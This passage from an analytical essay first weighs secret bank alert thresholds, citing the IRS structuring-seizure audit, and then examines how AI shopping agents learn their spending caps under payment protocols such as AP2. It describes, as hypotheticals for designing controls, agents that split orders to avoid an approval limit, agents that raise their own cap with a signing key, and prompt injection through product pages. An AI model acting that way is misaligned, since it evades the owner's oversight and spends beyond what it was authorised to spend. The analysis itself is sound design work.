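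These arguments about law are relevant to banks, even though banks are private companies, because the law requires every bank to monitor its customers. The café owner can't escape hidden thresholds by changing banks, the way a customer who dislikes a shop's rules can go to another shop.

### Rules for the public and rules for officials

Dan-Cohen (1984) gives a stronger reply in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, a paper on criminal law. It distinguishes conduct rules, for how the public should behave, from decision rules, for how officials should treat people. Dan-Cohen imagines the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms, where each group hears only the rules meant for it.

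His main example is duress, which means committing a crime because of a threat. If the law excuses people who do this, others may give in to threats too easily, but if it punishes them, it may punish them for something the judge would also have done. With soundproof rooms, lawmakers can tell the public never to commit the crime and tell judges not to punish those who acted under duress. In real life the separation is only partial, because people can learn about rules addressed to others.

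On this view, an alert threshold is a decision rule for bank staff. The conduct rules, which forbid laundering money and splitting cash to avoid a report, are public. A $7,000 threshold forbids nothing, so the café owner may lawfully deposit $8,000 and doesn't need to know the threshold to obey the law. Even Fuller's principle seems to allow a secret threshold, since it covers only rules that a person "is expected to observe". Fuller's criticism of Rex for changing the rules so often that his subjects can't plan by them doesn't apply to a bank that changes its alert threshold every few months, because customers aren't supposed to plan around it.

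The comparison with duress is imperfect, because the hidden rule in that example spares people a punishment. As Dan-Cohen notes, nobody is likely to complain about that. A hidden alert threshold exposes a customer to scrutiny she didn't expect. Dan-Cohen doesn't endorse telling the public and officials different things. He concludes that it is compatible with the rule of law but leaves moral dilemmas that nobody can escape. Celano thinks even its compatibility with the rule of law is debatable.

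Many people would also object to some secret rules for officials. *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) criticises those that have governed US surveillance programmes, terrorist watch lists and targeted killings. A man on a watch list never needed to know its criteria to obey the law, but he still has reason to complain if they are bad.

### When the bank closes the account

Suppose the café owner's bank closes any small-business account that triggers three alerts in a year, and her takings from three busy weekends trigger three. She obeyed the law without knowing the threshold, but she needed to know it to keep her account. If she had known it, she could have sent the bank her invoices in advance or encouraged more customers to pay by card.

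To classify a rule like this one, Dan-Cohen asks whether lawmakers, given the rule's purpose, would announce it to the public if the two rooms really were soundproof. The answer for the bank depends on why it closes accounts. If it does so because cash is expensive to handle, it would be pleased if she deposited less. Its limit is then a conduct rule, and the bank has no good reason to hide it.

If the bank is looking for launderers, it has a reason to tell only its staff the alert threshold, because launderers who knew it could adjust their deposits. But three alerts are then a reason to investigate the customer, and the bank should base its decision on what it finds. A bank that closes accounts automatically after three alerts punishes customers for crossing a line it never meant them to see. Dan-Cohen's distinction therefore justifies keeping the alert threshold secret, but not closing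 an account because the customer crossed it.

When a bank closes flagged accounts without investigating them, honest customers suffer for its mistakes, even if the bank is right that it can't afford to investigate every customer it flags and that closing accounts is cheaper.

### Contesting a decision

In *The Rule of Law and Equality*, publicity requires officials to explain on request how they applied a rule and to let the person affected argue about whether it fits her case, as well as requiring that the rules be available. This standard is for governments that use force against their subjects, but it is a useful guide to what a bank customer would need.

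A customer can often contest a decision without knowing the threshold. If the bank tells her that it is worried about four deposits of $8,000, she can show it the contracts for the four weddings she was paid for. But she can't check whether the bank applied the threshold correctly. It may have counted one deposit twice, or used a threshold meant for students' personal accounts. An ombudsman or a court could check this for her without revealing the figure. So the facts the bank relied on are generally more useful to her than the threshold, as long as someone else can make that check.

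A customer can't contest a silent alert because she doesn't know about it. This matters little if an employee dismisses the alert the next day, but more if it stays on her file and counts against her when the bank decides whether to close her account.

### What secrecy can hide

A bank could secretly set a lower threshold for customers born in certain countries. Publishing its rules would expose this, and the prospect of publication would probably discourage it.

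But publishing a threshold would leave many unfair effects in place. A threshold of $7,000 in cash applies to everybody, yet it mostly affects people who are paid in cash. Customers who read the figure would not learn who triggers it. To find that out, somebody has to count the alerts for each group, which is possible whether or not the threshold is public.

### Lawful money under a public line

Publishing a threshold helps informed offenders most, because they have the strongest reason to plan around it. It can also harm people whose money is lawful. Someone who has heard that depositing more than $10,000 leads to paperwork, but not that avoiding the paperwork is a crime, may keep deposits below that amount and look like a launderer.

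The best evidence that this happens is *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The report examined cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which IRS investigators had seized assets mainly for structuring. The investigators had used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner.

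TIGTA randomly sampled 306 of the 431 investigations. It dropped five that didn't meet its criteria and could not classify another 23. In 252 of the remaining 278, or 91%, it found no evidence that the money came from a crime or that the owner was using it for one. Investigators established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government took and kept $17.1 million.

The investigators relied mainly on the pattern of transactions. TIGTA had suitable documents for 235 cases, and 209 of them listed cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. But 68 also listed some above $10,000, so these customers apparently weren't always trying to avoid a report. Agents usually interviewed the owners only after seizing the money.

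| What the owner said or knew | Number of interviews, out of 229 |
|---|---|
| Knew that cash above $10,000 required some kind of form | 166 |
| Admitted keeping transactions under $10,000 on purpose | 166 |
| Both of the above | 141 |
| Gave a reasonable business explanation, such as a limit in an insurance policy | 54 |
| Gave another reason, such as bank fees, safety or the hassle of forms | 30 |
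| Wanted to keep the transactions from the government | 39 |

Many of these owners had probably committed structuring, since the law no longer requires them to know that it is illegal. But 59 apparently didn't know about the form, and the offence requires that knowledge. TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered the business explanations of 43 of the 54 owners who had one. In the 252 cases involving legally obtained money, only one owner fought the seizure until a judge decided the case, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

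Richard Weber, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, replied that the structuring law makes no distinction between legal and illegal money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. He was right about the law, but TIGTA complained that the IRS's own procedures described the seizures as a way to disrupt criminal enterprises, and agents mostly did not use them that way. Another of Rex's failures in Fuller's story is that he does not apply his rules as he announced them.

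The IRS had already changed its policy in October 2014 and now pursues such seizures of money from lawful sources only in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015.

The 91% is a share of seizures, so it doesn't show what proportion of people who stay under $10,000 are honest. Some federal prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" cases, in which the government seized the money early and negotiated a settlement. That may have favoured cases against shopkeepers with money in an ordinary bank account. A launderer who deposited $2,000 at a time would probably not appear in the sample. The review does show that a well-known threshold can catch many people who have no other crime to hide.

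Most of these owners would probably have been better off knowing neither the $10,000 figure nor the ban on structuring than knowing only the figure. They would have deposited their cash as it came in, and the bank would have filed some CTRs. A public threshold is therefore fairer if the authorities publicise the ban as widely as the number.

### How many of the people flagged are guilty?

Both public and hidden thresholds produce many false positives, because few customers launder money. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are launderers. Its rule flags 60% of the launderers and 2% of everyone else:

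0.60 × 1,000 = 600 launderers

0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980 honest customers

The bank flags 20,580 people and misses 400 launderers. Only 2% of honest customers are flagged, but 97.1% of flagged customers are honest. These two figures are easy to confuse, and an employee who confuses them may treat an alert as strong evidence of guilt.

| Rule | Launderers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flagged who are guilty |
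|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 600 | 19,980 | 2.9% |
| Catches every launderer | 1,000 | 19,980 | 4.8% |
| Flags half as many honest customers | 600 | 9,990 | 5.7% |
| Published, and both groups adjust | 300 | 9,990 | 2.9% |

The last row assumes that publishing the threshold lets half of the launderers and half of the honest customers who would otherwise be flagged avoid it. The share of flagged people who are guilty stays the same, but the bank flags 9,990 fewer honest customers and 300 fewer launderers. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the bank does to the people it flags. If it quietly dismisses the false alerts, honest customers gain little from avoiding alerts they would never have noticed, and letting 300 more launderers escape is a serious loss.

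The balance changes if alerts lead to closed accounts. Suppose staff review all 20,580 alerts under the original rule, clear 95% of the honest customers and 20% of the launderers, and close the remaining accounts. Of the closed accounts, 480 belong to launderers and 999 to honest customers. Even after a fairly accurate review, about two-thirds of the people who lose their accounts are innocent.

### Who bears the errors?

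The average of 2% can hide large differences between customers. If a tenth of the honest customers run cash businesses or are paid in cash, the rule could flag 11% of them and only 1% of the others, and the average would still be 2%.

| Honest customers | Number | Flagged | Wrongly closed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly use cash | 99,900 | 10,989 | 549 |
| Mostly use cards and transfers | 899,100 | 8,991 | 450 |
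| Total | 999,000 | 19,980 | 999 |

The cash users are 10% of the honest customers but receive 55% of the false alerts. The same people may also be flagged year after year, since a café that takes a lot of cash this year will probably do so next year.

The seizures were similarly concentrated under a public line. Of the 252 cases with lawful money, 210 involved businesses, mostly ones that handle cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Location also seems to have mattered, since five of the IRS's 25 field offices conducted 45% of the investigations that led to civil seizures for structuring. TIGTA also found that cases with similar facts had different outcomes.

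The allegations behind the 2025 executive order on "fair banking" concern a different kind of inequality, but they can't show how often banks close accounts because of customers' views. A religious charity may have lost its account because of prejudice, or because it collected a lot of cash or sent money to a country the bank considers risky. An investigator would have to compare it with secular charities that handled their money in the same way to tell these explanations apart.

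Banks would find it difficult to measure bias in their alerts, even if they wanted to. A bank can compare how often it flags different groups if it knows which customers belong to each. But a higher rate could mean more mistakes or more crime, and banks seldom learn which of their suspicions were right. Comparing how often staff clear the alerts for each group helps only if the staff are unbiased.

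### Publishing the kind of rule

A bank could publish the kinds of behaviour it monitors but keep the amounts secret. Immanuel Kant's test of publicity helps explain why this might be acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public.

Taken literally, the test rules out too much. The encyclopedia gives the example of a government planning a surprise operation against a local mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the operation, but that doesn't make it unjust. The government can still announce its general policy of raiding criminal groups without warning. Similarly, a bank can say, "We review patterns of cash deposits, including deposits below $10,000, and we don't publish the amounts."

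Almost any policy can pass this test if its wording is general enough. "We monitor accounts for unusual activity" would pass, but the café owner couldn't use it. In a better notice, the bank would say that it compares her cash deposits with the turnover she reported when she opened the account, and that she should tell it if her business grows. An honest customer could act on this, and a launderer would still have to make his deposits fit a believable business. But she still wouldn't know whether the bank's threshold was reasonable or the same for everybody.

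### Giving reasons afterwards

Cohen (2009), in *The Rule of Law as the Rule of Reasons*, argues that contemporary legal thinking treats the rule of law as inseparable from the principle that decision-makers should justify their decisions. Reasons help a bank customer because they concern her own case. Giving them also preserves more secrecy than publishing the threshold would, since only people who have already been affected receive them.

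In 210 of the 229 interviews that TIGTA reviewed, agents asked for the owner's explanation after seizing the money, so the judges who approved the seizures hadn't heard it. TIGTA accepted that there can be a good reason to wait, since an owner who is warned may move the money. A bank often has less need to hurry. It could ask the café owner about her deposits before closing her account and, where the law allows, limit large withdrawals in the meantime if it feared the money would disappear.

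Giving customers reasons for decisions has two drawbacks. The ban on tipping off limits what the bank can say when customers most want an explanation. And if a bank explains many decisions precisely, customers can compare the explanations and work out the threshold. Dan-Cohen sees the same problem in his thought experiment about soundproof rooms, since the public might guess the decision rules from the pattern of outcomes.

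### Letting somebody else check the numbers

An independent auditor could examine a threshold without publishing it. US bank examiners already do part of this job, but they mainly ask whether a bank's monitoring suits its risks. An examiner who worries about missed launderers will tend to favour lower thresholds, which flag more honest customers. An auditor checking for fairness would also have to ask how many honest customers each threshold flags, who they are, and whether a different threshold would catch nearly as many launderers.

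In the example above, the auditor might ask the bank to test a separate threshold for cash businesses that would cut their false alert rate from 11% to 5%, sparing 5,994 honest customers an alert. The bank could then check how many of the suspicious cases it had already found among cash businesses would have been missed under the new threshold. The auditor could publish both results without revealing either threshold.

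TIGTA's review shows that this is feasible. Its auditors read the files of 301 investigations and found a pattern that no single owner could have seen. The published version blacks out some passages on how agents established grounds for a seizure, because those details might help people get around the law. Readers can still learn how many owners had lawful money and how much they lost.

It also shows how much an auditor depends on the audited body's willingness to give access and to change. TIGTA reported long delays and said a substantial amount of the information it requested was at first improperly withheld or redacted. The IRS agreed with five of the nine recommendations and partly agreed with another. It rejected a recommendation to adopt procedures aimed at fair and consistent outcomes. In June 2016, before the review came out, the IRS began inviting owners to petition for their money,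 but it disputed TIGTA's view that it should simply return the $17.1 million.

The review began after a newspaper reported the seizures and the IRS changed its policy. The owners knew that their money was gone, and some testified before Congress. Customers who trigger a silent alert can't complain like this, so an auditor of hidden thresholds would have to sample alerts regularly, including those that staff dismissed.

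## What are AI agents told about their spending limits?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, for example by making purchases. An agent that shops for someone can usually see its spending cap, because in the main payment protocols the agent proposes or sets that cap. Like a human customer, it can't see the card issuer's fraud rules. It is much less clear how well agents keep to a cap they know, because the best-known experiments in which agents handled money didn't test this.

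### Agent payments in late 2026

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, in which an agent needs a signed, machine-readable statement, called a mandate, of what it may buy and how much it may spend. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol instead uses a payment token, which replaces the card details and works only at one merchant, up to a set amount and until a set time.

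Visa and Mastercard are adapting the tokens they already use for card payments to payments by AI agents. Arvinte (2026), in *Roboții AI încep să facă plăți cu cardul*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, writes that these tokens can carry a spending limit, details of the products the customer wants, and a level of trust in the agent. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, Mastercard's Agent Pay checks that the buyer has authorised the agent, and its Verifiable Intent records what the buyer wanted. Visa (2026) reports that more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets have joined its Agentic Ready programme, which tests how companies recognise and process payments by agents.

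Few people pay through AI agents yet. Mastercard's chief executive said on its third-quarter earnings call that the volumes weren't yet significant. The software company Lumar knew of no verified production use of AP2 by outside companies as of 28 July 2026. The specifications show what information agents and merchants are supposed to have, but there is little experience of how this works in practice.

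### One purchase under Google's protocol

Suppose the café owner wants a pair of limited-edition gold trainers and asks her agent to buy them for no more than $200 while she is at work. The shoes, the price and the fields below come from the protocol's example.

The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists what the agent may buy and where, and the Payment Mandate sets out how much it may pay and to whom. Both are "open" because the agent hasn't put together an order yet. The owner sees the drafts on a screen that AP2 calls the trusted surface and approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The agent then acts on its own.

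When the agent finds the shoes for $199, it fills in "closed" versions of both mandates with the details of the order and signs them with its own key. The company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet, compares the closed Payment Mandate with the open one and releases a payment token if they match. The merchant compares the closed and open Checkout Mandates. The merchant's payment processor checks the payment again before it goes ahead.

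| Limit | Field in the open mandate | What the owner approves | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | `payment.amount_range` | At most 20000 US cents | `payment_amount` of 19900 |
| Merchant | `payment.allowed_payees` | Demo Merchant | `payee` is Demo Merchant |
| Item | `checkout.line_items` | One pair of the gold trainers | The same pair, in women's size 9 |
| Expiry | `exp` | One hour after the mandate's creation | The agent signs the payment after 13 seconds |

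The open mandates also name the agent's key, so a thief couldn't use stolen mandates without that key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still gives the agent time to finish.

The documentation is inconsistent about how to write amounts. It defines the maximum in `payment.amount_range` as a whole number of cents, but a short example of the same field uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that read a limit of 20000 cents as 20000 dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what the owner intended. A person would probably notice the mistake, but the check is automatic.

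### Who chooses the cap?

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent works out what the user wants and drafts the mandates. If the café owner says "$200" and the agent writes $2,000, she is protected only if she notices the error before approving it. The trusted surface must run on ordinary program code, not a language model, which makes it harder for an agent to show her one amount and have her sign another.

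The user can sign her agent's spending cap with a digital credential from an outside issuer, or the company that provides the agent can sign for her after she agrees. In the second arrangement, the company must keep its signing key out of the agent's reach, because an agent that could use the key could give itself a higher cap.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol sets similar limits. Its *Delegate payment* requires a `max_amount`, a `currency`, a `merchant_id`, an `expires_at` and the identifier of a single checkout. One of its examples allows a payment of up to $50 to the merchant `acme_corp` until noon on 13 February 2026. Each token can be used for only one purchase, and OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* ties its limits to the purchase the user has approved.

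Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the agent sets the maximum to match the total of the transaction, so this kind of cap doesn't necessarily reflect the user's budget. For the trainers, the cap would be $199, so a dishonest seller couldn't charge $250. But if the agent had picked a $450 pair, it would have set the cap at $450. The cap protects the café owner from the seller and from anyone who steals the token, but she relies on approving the purchase for protection from the agent.

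The same is true of the single-use virtual cards that Stripe offers where an agent can't use the networks' tokens. Stripe issues each card for the exact price and then charges the customer's real card. According to Arvinte, merchants dislike these cards because they can cost more to accept and complicate returns. Mastercard has said it doesn't support them as a solution.

"Agent" also has a wider meaning in these documents than in ordinary speech. In Stripe's guide, the agent has its own Stripe account, where it stores customers' payment methods. "Agent" here means a company's whole application, and the language model is only one part of it. The application needs the cap to create the token, but its developer can decide whether to pass it to the model.

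### A cap in the system and a cap in the instructions

If the café owner types "don't spend more than $200" into a chat and no other control enforces that limit, nothing stops a $219 payment when the agent loses or misinterprets the instruction. The agent might also follow a different instruction hidden in a product page, an attack known as prompt injection.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary code to check each purchase against the mandate, even at companies that otherwise use language models. A hijacked agent can still make a bad purchase, but only within the limits the owner approved.

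Those limits may be loose. Arvinte reports that payment executives have seen frauds in which agents buy from fake shops that never deliver. A $200 cap would reduce the loss from such a fraud, and a list of allowed merchants could prevent it.

A spending limit also doesn't control what the agent buys. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a company card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. If the café owner authorised $900 for a coffee grinder and the agent bought an $850 television, a card with a $900 limit would accept the payment. Under AP2, the merchant would have to reject the order because a television isn't on the list in the Checkout Mandate.

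### Splitting a purchase

Suppose the café's agent may spend up to $500 at a time on supplies without asking, and the café needs $900 of coffee beans. The agent could place two orders of $450, much as a depositor splits $12,000 in cash. Whether the payments go through depends on which limits the mandate contains.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* page lists a limit on each payment, a limit on how often the agent may reuse the mandate, and a total budget for all payments. The budget is like a velocity limit's cap on total spending, but it covers the whole life of the mandate rather than a moving period.

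| Limits in the mandate | First order, $450 | Second order, $450, same day |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per payment, any number of payments | Accepted | Accepted |
| $500 per payment, one payment a week | Accepted | Refused until a week has passed |
| $500 per payment, total budget of $500 | Accepted | Refused, because the total would be $900 |

Like an aggregation rule, the budget applies to the agent's combined spending, and the owner has to ask for it separately. Somebody also has to keep a running total.

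If the mandate allows no reuse, the second order should also fail, but this protection is weaker because it depends mainly on the agent's own software. The agent must not use the same open mandate again unless it has received a rejection. Under AP2, the wallet, the card network and the processor must reject a single payment above the cap, but they "may" reject a second payment. The documentation suggests having ordinary code control the agent's signing key, so that a misled model couldn't sign two payments.

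An exact shopping list makes it harder to split an order. If the Checkout Mandate requires 30 bags of beans, an order for 15 doesn't satisfy it, so both halves would fail. But a business that wants its agent to restock whenever supplies run low can't always write such a list in advance.

Stripe may be adding a similar repeating limit to its tokens. Stripe's documentation for an unreleased version of its software includes a `recurring_interval`, after which a token's spending limit resets. A $500 limit that reset weekly would let an agent spend $2,000 in four weeks.

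### Who can read which limit?

The owner, the agent, the merchant and the issuer each know some of the limits on a purchase, but none necessarily knows them all.

| Limit | User | Agent | Merchant | Card issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in an AP2 Payment Mandate | Approves it | Drafts it | Can read it if it processes its own payments | May receive it |
| Items in an AP2 Checkout Mandate | Approves them | Drafts them | Reads those relevant to the order | Doesn't normally receive them |
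| Cap on a Stripe token | Approves the purchase | Sets it | Can look it up | Not specified |
| Budget given only in the agent's instructions | Knows it if she wrote it | Knows it | Learns it only if the agent reveals it | Doesn't know it |
| The issuer's velocity limits and fraud rules | May know that some exist | Doesn't know them | Doesn't know them | Sets them |

AP2 requires the agent to reveal only the parts of an open mandate that a company needs for its check. If the owner allowed five shops, the shop that gets the order doesn't have to learn about the other four.

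The cap is sensitive when it is higher than the price. A merchant who knew that the owner would pay up to $200 would have little reason to offer the trainers for $150. When the user isn't present for a purchase, AP2 sends the open Payment Mandate to the wallet, the merchant's payment processor, and possibly the card network. But the protocol lets a merchant act as its own processor, and a merchant that did so would receive the cap along with the payment.

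A seller who accepts a Stripe token can read its maximum, its expiry time and the amount already charged, according to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*. The maximum normally equals the price, so it reveals little. Stripe may also show the seller estimates of the chance that the card is stolen, that a bot is using it, and that the issuer will decline it, each with a recommendation to block the payment or continue. The guide doesn't include the cut-offs for these recommendations.

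The Agentic Commerce Protocol also requires each request for a token to include at least one risk signal, which consists of a score and a recommended action, such as manual review. The owner's purchase can therefore depend on a score she never sees, even though she knows her exact spending cap.

Some banks also apply rules to agents as a group. Arvinte reports that JPMorgan Chase has blocked agents that try to pay with card details their users gave them directly, and has delayed adopting the networks' agent tokens. JPMorgan could therefore refuse a $20 payment from a customer's agent whose cap is $200. JPMorgan's position is mixed, since Visa lists J.P. Morgan Payments, which serves merchants, as joining its programme for accepting payments by agents.

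### What the agent learns from a refusal

AP2 requires the company that checks a mandate to return a signed receipt, whether it accepts or rejects the purchase. A rejection must include an error code and may include a written explanation. AP2 defines four error codes for mandates.

| Code | Meaning | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| `invalid_credential` | The mandate fails verification | The attempt ends |
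| `invalid_mandate` | The mandate doesn't authorise the purchase | The attempt ends |
| `unresolved_constraint` | The company doesn't recognise a limit, or can't confirm that the purchase respects it | The user can approve the purchase herself |
| `mandates_not_supported` | The company doesn't accept mandates for this purchase | The user can pay in the ordinary way |

If a purchase costs $219 and the cap is $200, either of the middle two codes could apply. The choice matters to the owner because one code ends the purchase and the other lets her pay the extra $19. The agent has both figures, so it shouldn't need a refusal to discover the problem.

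The agent learns much less when the issuer refuses the payment. Suppose the $199 payment satisfies the mandate but would take the owner's card over a velocity limit. None of the four codes covers this. AP2 says only that the companies can communicate a decline appropriately, and doesn't require them to pass on the issuer's reason. The agent can rule out its own cap, but otherwise it may know as little as a shop that receives a vague decline code.

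The issuer may also require the owner to prove, on a trusted surface such as her banking app, that she authorized the purchase. So a hidden fraud rule can require her to act on a purchase she had left to the agent, even though the agent has kept within every limit it was given.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol shows the same contrast between its own limits and everyone else's. Stripe notifies both the agent and the seller when a token stops working, and the seller can see whether it was used up, had expired, or had been revoked. But the error codes the protocol lists for a failed token request cover problems such as an invalid card or too many requests, and none mentions suspected fraud. If a business charges a token that has expired or reached its limit, the payment fails. *Shared payment tokens*, by the billing company Lago, advises the business to obtain a new one.

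### Do agents keep to a budget they know?

Neither of the two 2025 experiments often cited on agents and money settles what agents are told about their spending limits. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions included its starting balance and a warning that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. The model lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, but it didn't go bankrupt. The experiment tested whether a model could run a business, and a model can do that badly without exceeding any spending limit.

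Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a seller much more than offering a better product. A customer can lose money this way even if every purchase is within her budget.

Neither experiment shows how often agents with a stated approval limit overspend, split purchases or stop to ask. It isn't clear that anyone has measured how often agents split a purchase to stay below such a limit. The structuring cases show that people do this with cash, but they can't show that an agent would, because an agent doesn't face a tax audit and may have learned different behavior.

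In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give several models the same shopping tasks, including some that can't be completed for less than $600, and tell half of the agents that any order above $500 needs approval. They would count how many asked for approval, gave up, exceeded the limit without asking, or placed two smaller orders. The other half would show how often agents split orders for innocent reasons, such as buying each item from its cheapest supplier.

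The researchers would also have to count attempted payments, not just completed ones. If the payment system blocks everything above $500, no agent will appear to have overspent, however often it tried. AP2's rejection receipts could supply this count once enough people use the protocol. The comparison group would also help to show whether agents treat the limit as a target. An agent that knows it may spend $500 might choose a $480 grinder when a $300 one would have been enough, and no payment system would refuse that purchase.

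## Should the limits on AI agents be disclosed, and to whom?

An AI agent and the person it buys for should normally both know the agent's spending limit. Secrecy is easier to justify for the checks that look for attempts to get around it. These judgements rest on arguments and a few partial tests, because nobody appears to have compared how the same agents behave with disclosed and hidden spending limits.

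### Four orders of $450

Suppose the café's agent may place orders of up to $500 without approval. The owner is catering a wedding and tells the agent to buy the supplies, which cost $1,800. The agent could ask her to approve a single order, or it could place four orders of $450 without asking her.

An agent that knows the limit can choose either course deliberately. An agent that doesn't know it will probably try to order everything at once, and the payment system will refuse. If the refusal gives no reason, the agent may try half the order, at $900, which also fails, then a quarter, at $450, which goes through. Three more orders of the same size complete the job. An agent trying to avoid asking the owner would place the same four orders, but this one never learned that she had to approve anything.

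Hiding the limit therefore doesn't prevent splitting, but an aggregation rule does if it compares the total of all the wedding orders with $500.

| | $500 limit on each order | $500 limit on all orders for the wedding |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the limit | It can ask for approval or place four orders of $450 | It has to ask, and can do so before buying anything |
| Agent doesn't know the limit | It may arrive at four orders of $450 by trial and error | It may buy $450 of supplies and then get stuck |

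If the limit is hidden and an aggregation rule applies, the owner could have only a quarter of the supplies two days before the wedding. Aggregation makes it more useful to tell the agent the limit, because the agent can no longer finish the job by trial and error.

The rule has to define a single purpose. For the wedding, the owner could count everything the agent buys under one instruction. That wouldn't work for a standing instruction such as "keep the café stocked", because the total would soon pass $500 and never come down. She would have to set a limit for each period, such as $500 a week. Counting by supplier would be simpler, but it would miss an agent that bought $450 of goods from each of four shops.

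Neither a single merchant nor the card issuer normally sees enough to add up an agent's orders. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, uses "goal data" to mean information about what an agent is trying to achieve and for whom. The company that runs the agent, called the operator here, usually has this information because the owner's instructions pass through its software. The operator is therefore the obvious candidate to add up the orders.

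### Planning and asking first

An agent that knows about the $500 limit can ask the owner in the morning, while the supplier's quote is still valid, instead of finding out at the checkout. Research on other kinds of budget suggests that knowing the limit matters. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes agents that could see how many searches and other actions they had left, and chose different strategies depending on the number. In an example without this information, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept searching until it had used up its allowance, and didn't answer the question correctly. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that developers should treat budget awareness as a "first-class objective".

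But an agent can know its budget and still manage it badly. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether five leading agents could predict how much more of a budget a task would need, and warn when they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between an agent's general ability and its budget awareness was only about 0.35, so differences in ability account for about 12% (0.35²) of the differences in budget awareness. The owner can't assume that a more capable agent will notice earlier that it is unlikely to finish within budget.

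Her $500 limit also differs from a fixed allowance, because she can raise it if the agent asks. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes that agents check their employer's rules before each action. In one scenario, an agent has access to a rule that orders above $10,000 need approval. Before placing a $45,000 order, it stops and asks a manager. The scenario illustrates the proposed behaviour but doesn't measure how often agents would act this way.

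The same proposal lets an agent correct a plan that breaks a rule. In another scenario, the agent replaces an unverified supplier with a verified one. That is sensible for suppliers, but an agent could also "correct" the $45,000 order by splitting it into five orders of $9,000. The agent in the $45,000 scenario concludes that no change of plan would make the order acceptable, which is true only if the rule treats the five smaller orders as one.

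An agent also needs to know what to do above the limit. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) includes a sample purchasing procedure in which the reader must confirm that an expense is below $250. Anything larger is "out of scope", with no instruction on whom to ask about it. An agent trained to complete its tasks might look for a way to make the expense smaller. The owner would do better to write "above $500, send me the full order and wait".

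Asking takes up somebody's time, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the payment. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, put the median payment in their data at $0.007 and the cost of one human review at 143 times as much, or about $1. A dollar is a small price for checking $1,800 of supplies. For an agent that buys data in thousands of tiny payments, only a total budget makes sense. (Srivastava and Paul work for the company Gordon AI, and their payment records come from just six agents, one of which made 81.6% of the payments.)

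Too many requests can also make people careless. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from IMDA, the Singaporean government agency responsible for digital industries, advises companies to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long each review takes. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without reading it. If the owner set her limit at $20, she might get so many requests that she approved the $1,800 order without looking.

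### Refusals and responsibility

An agent that can't interpret a refusal may keep trying, which can cost money. In Srivastava and Paul's simulated traffic, 20.3% of payments fail, agents retry 70% of those, and 65% of the retries lead to a second payment for the same thing. The cause is that the agent doesn't mark the retry as a repeat of the original payment. The share of all payments that end in a double charge is

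0.203 × 0.70 × 0.65 ≈ 0.092

or about 92 in every 1,000. These are payments that failed to settle properly, whereas a refusal for exceeding a limit normally takes no money. An agent that can't tell the two kinds of failure apart may nevertheless react to both in the same way.

The operator could prevent pointless retries without disclosing the limit by returning a message such as "the account holder must approve this order", so that the agent stops and asks for approval. But the agent could soon estimate the limit anyway, for example after a $450 order went through and a $900 order failed.

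Disclosure also helps settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose the agent placed four orders of $450. If the owner and the operator agreed on a limit of $500 for each order, the agent stayed within its authority. If they agreed on $500 for the whole wedding, it exceeded its authority with the second order, and the owner can complain to the operator. If nobody told the owner the limit, she has no agreed figure to cite in a complaint.

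Mills argues that consumers must be able to give agents limited, revocable authority, and that firms must be able to verify that authority in real time. A bank that can't tell who would bear a loss will probably make the customer confirm every step, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent.

The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that the UK's competition regulator confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to purchases by AI agents, and that American Express launched a purchase protection for them in April. Neither fact establishes who would pay for the wedding supplies if the owner refused.

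The argument from responsibility supports telling the owner and the operator about the limit, but not necessarily the merchant. A merchant needs to know whether the agent has authority for the order. A merchant that also knew about the $500 limit could help the agent avoid it by offering to split the order into four invoices of $450 each.

### A number to aim for

The main argument for hiding a limit from an agent is that the agent may treat it as a target. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) provides some evidence from customer service. Its system capped each refund at $500. When a customer asked for $1,200, the agent was supposed to pass the request to someone with more authority.

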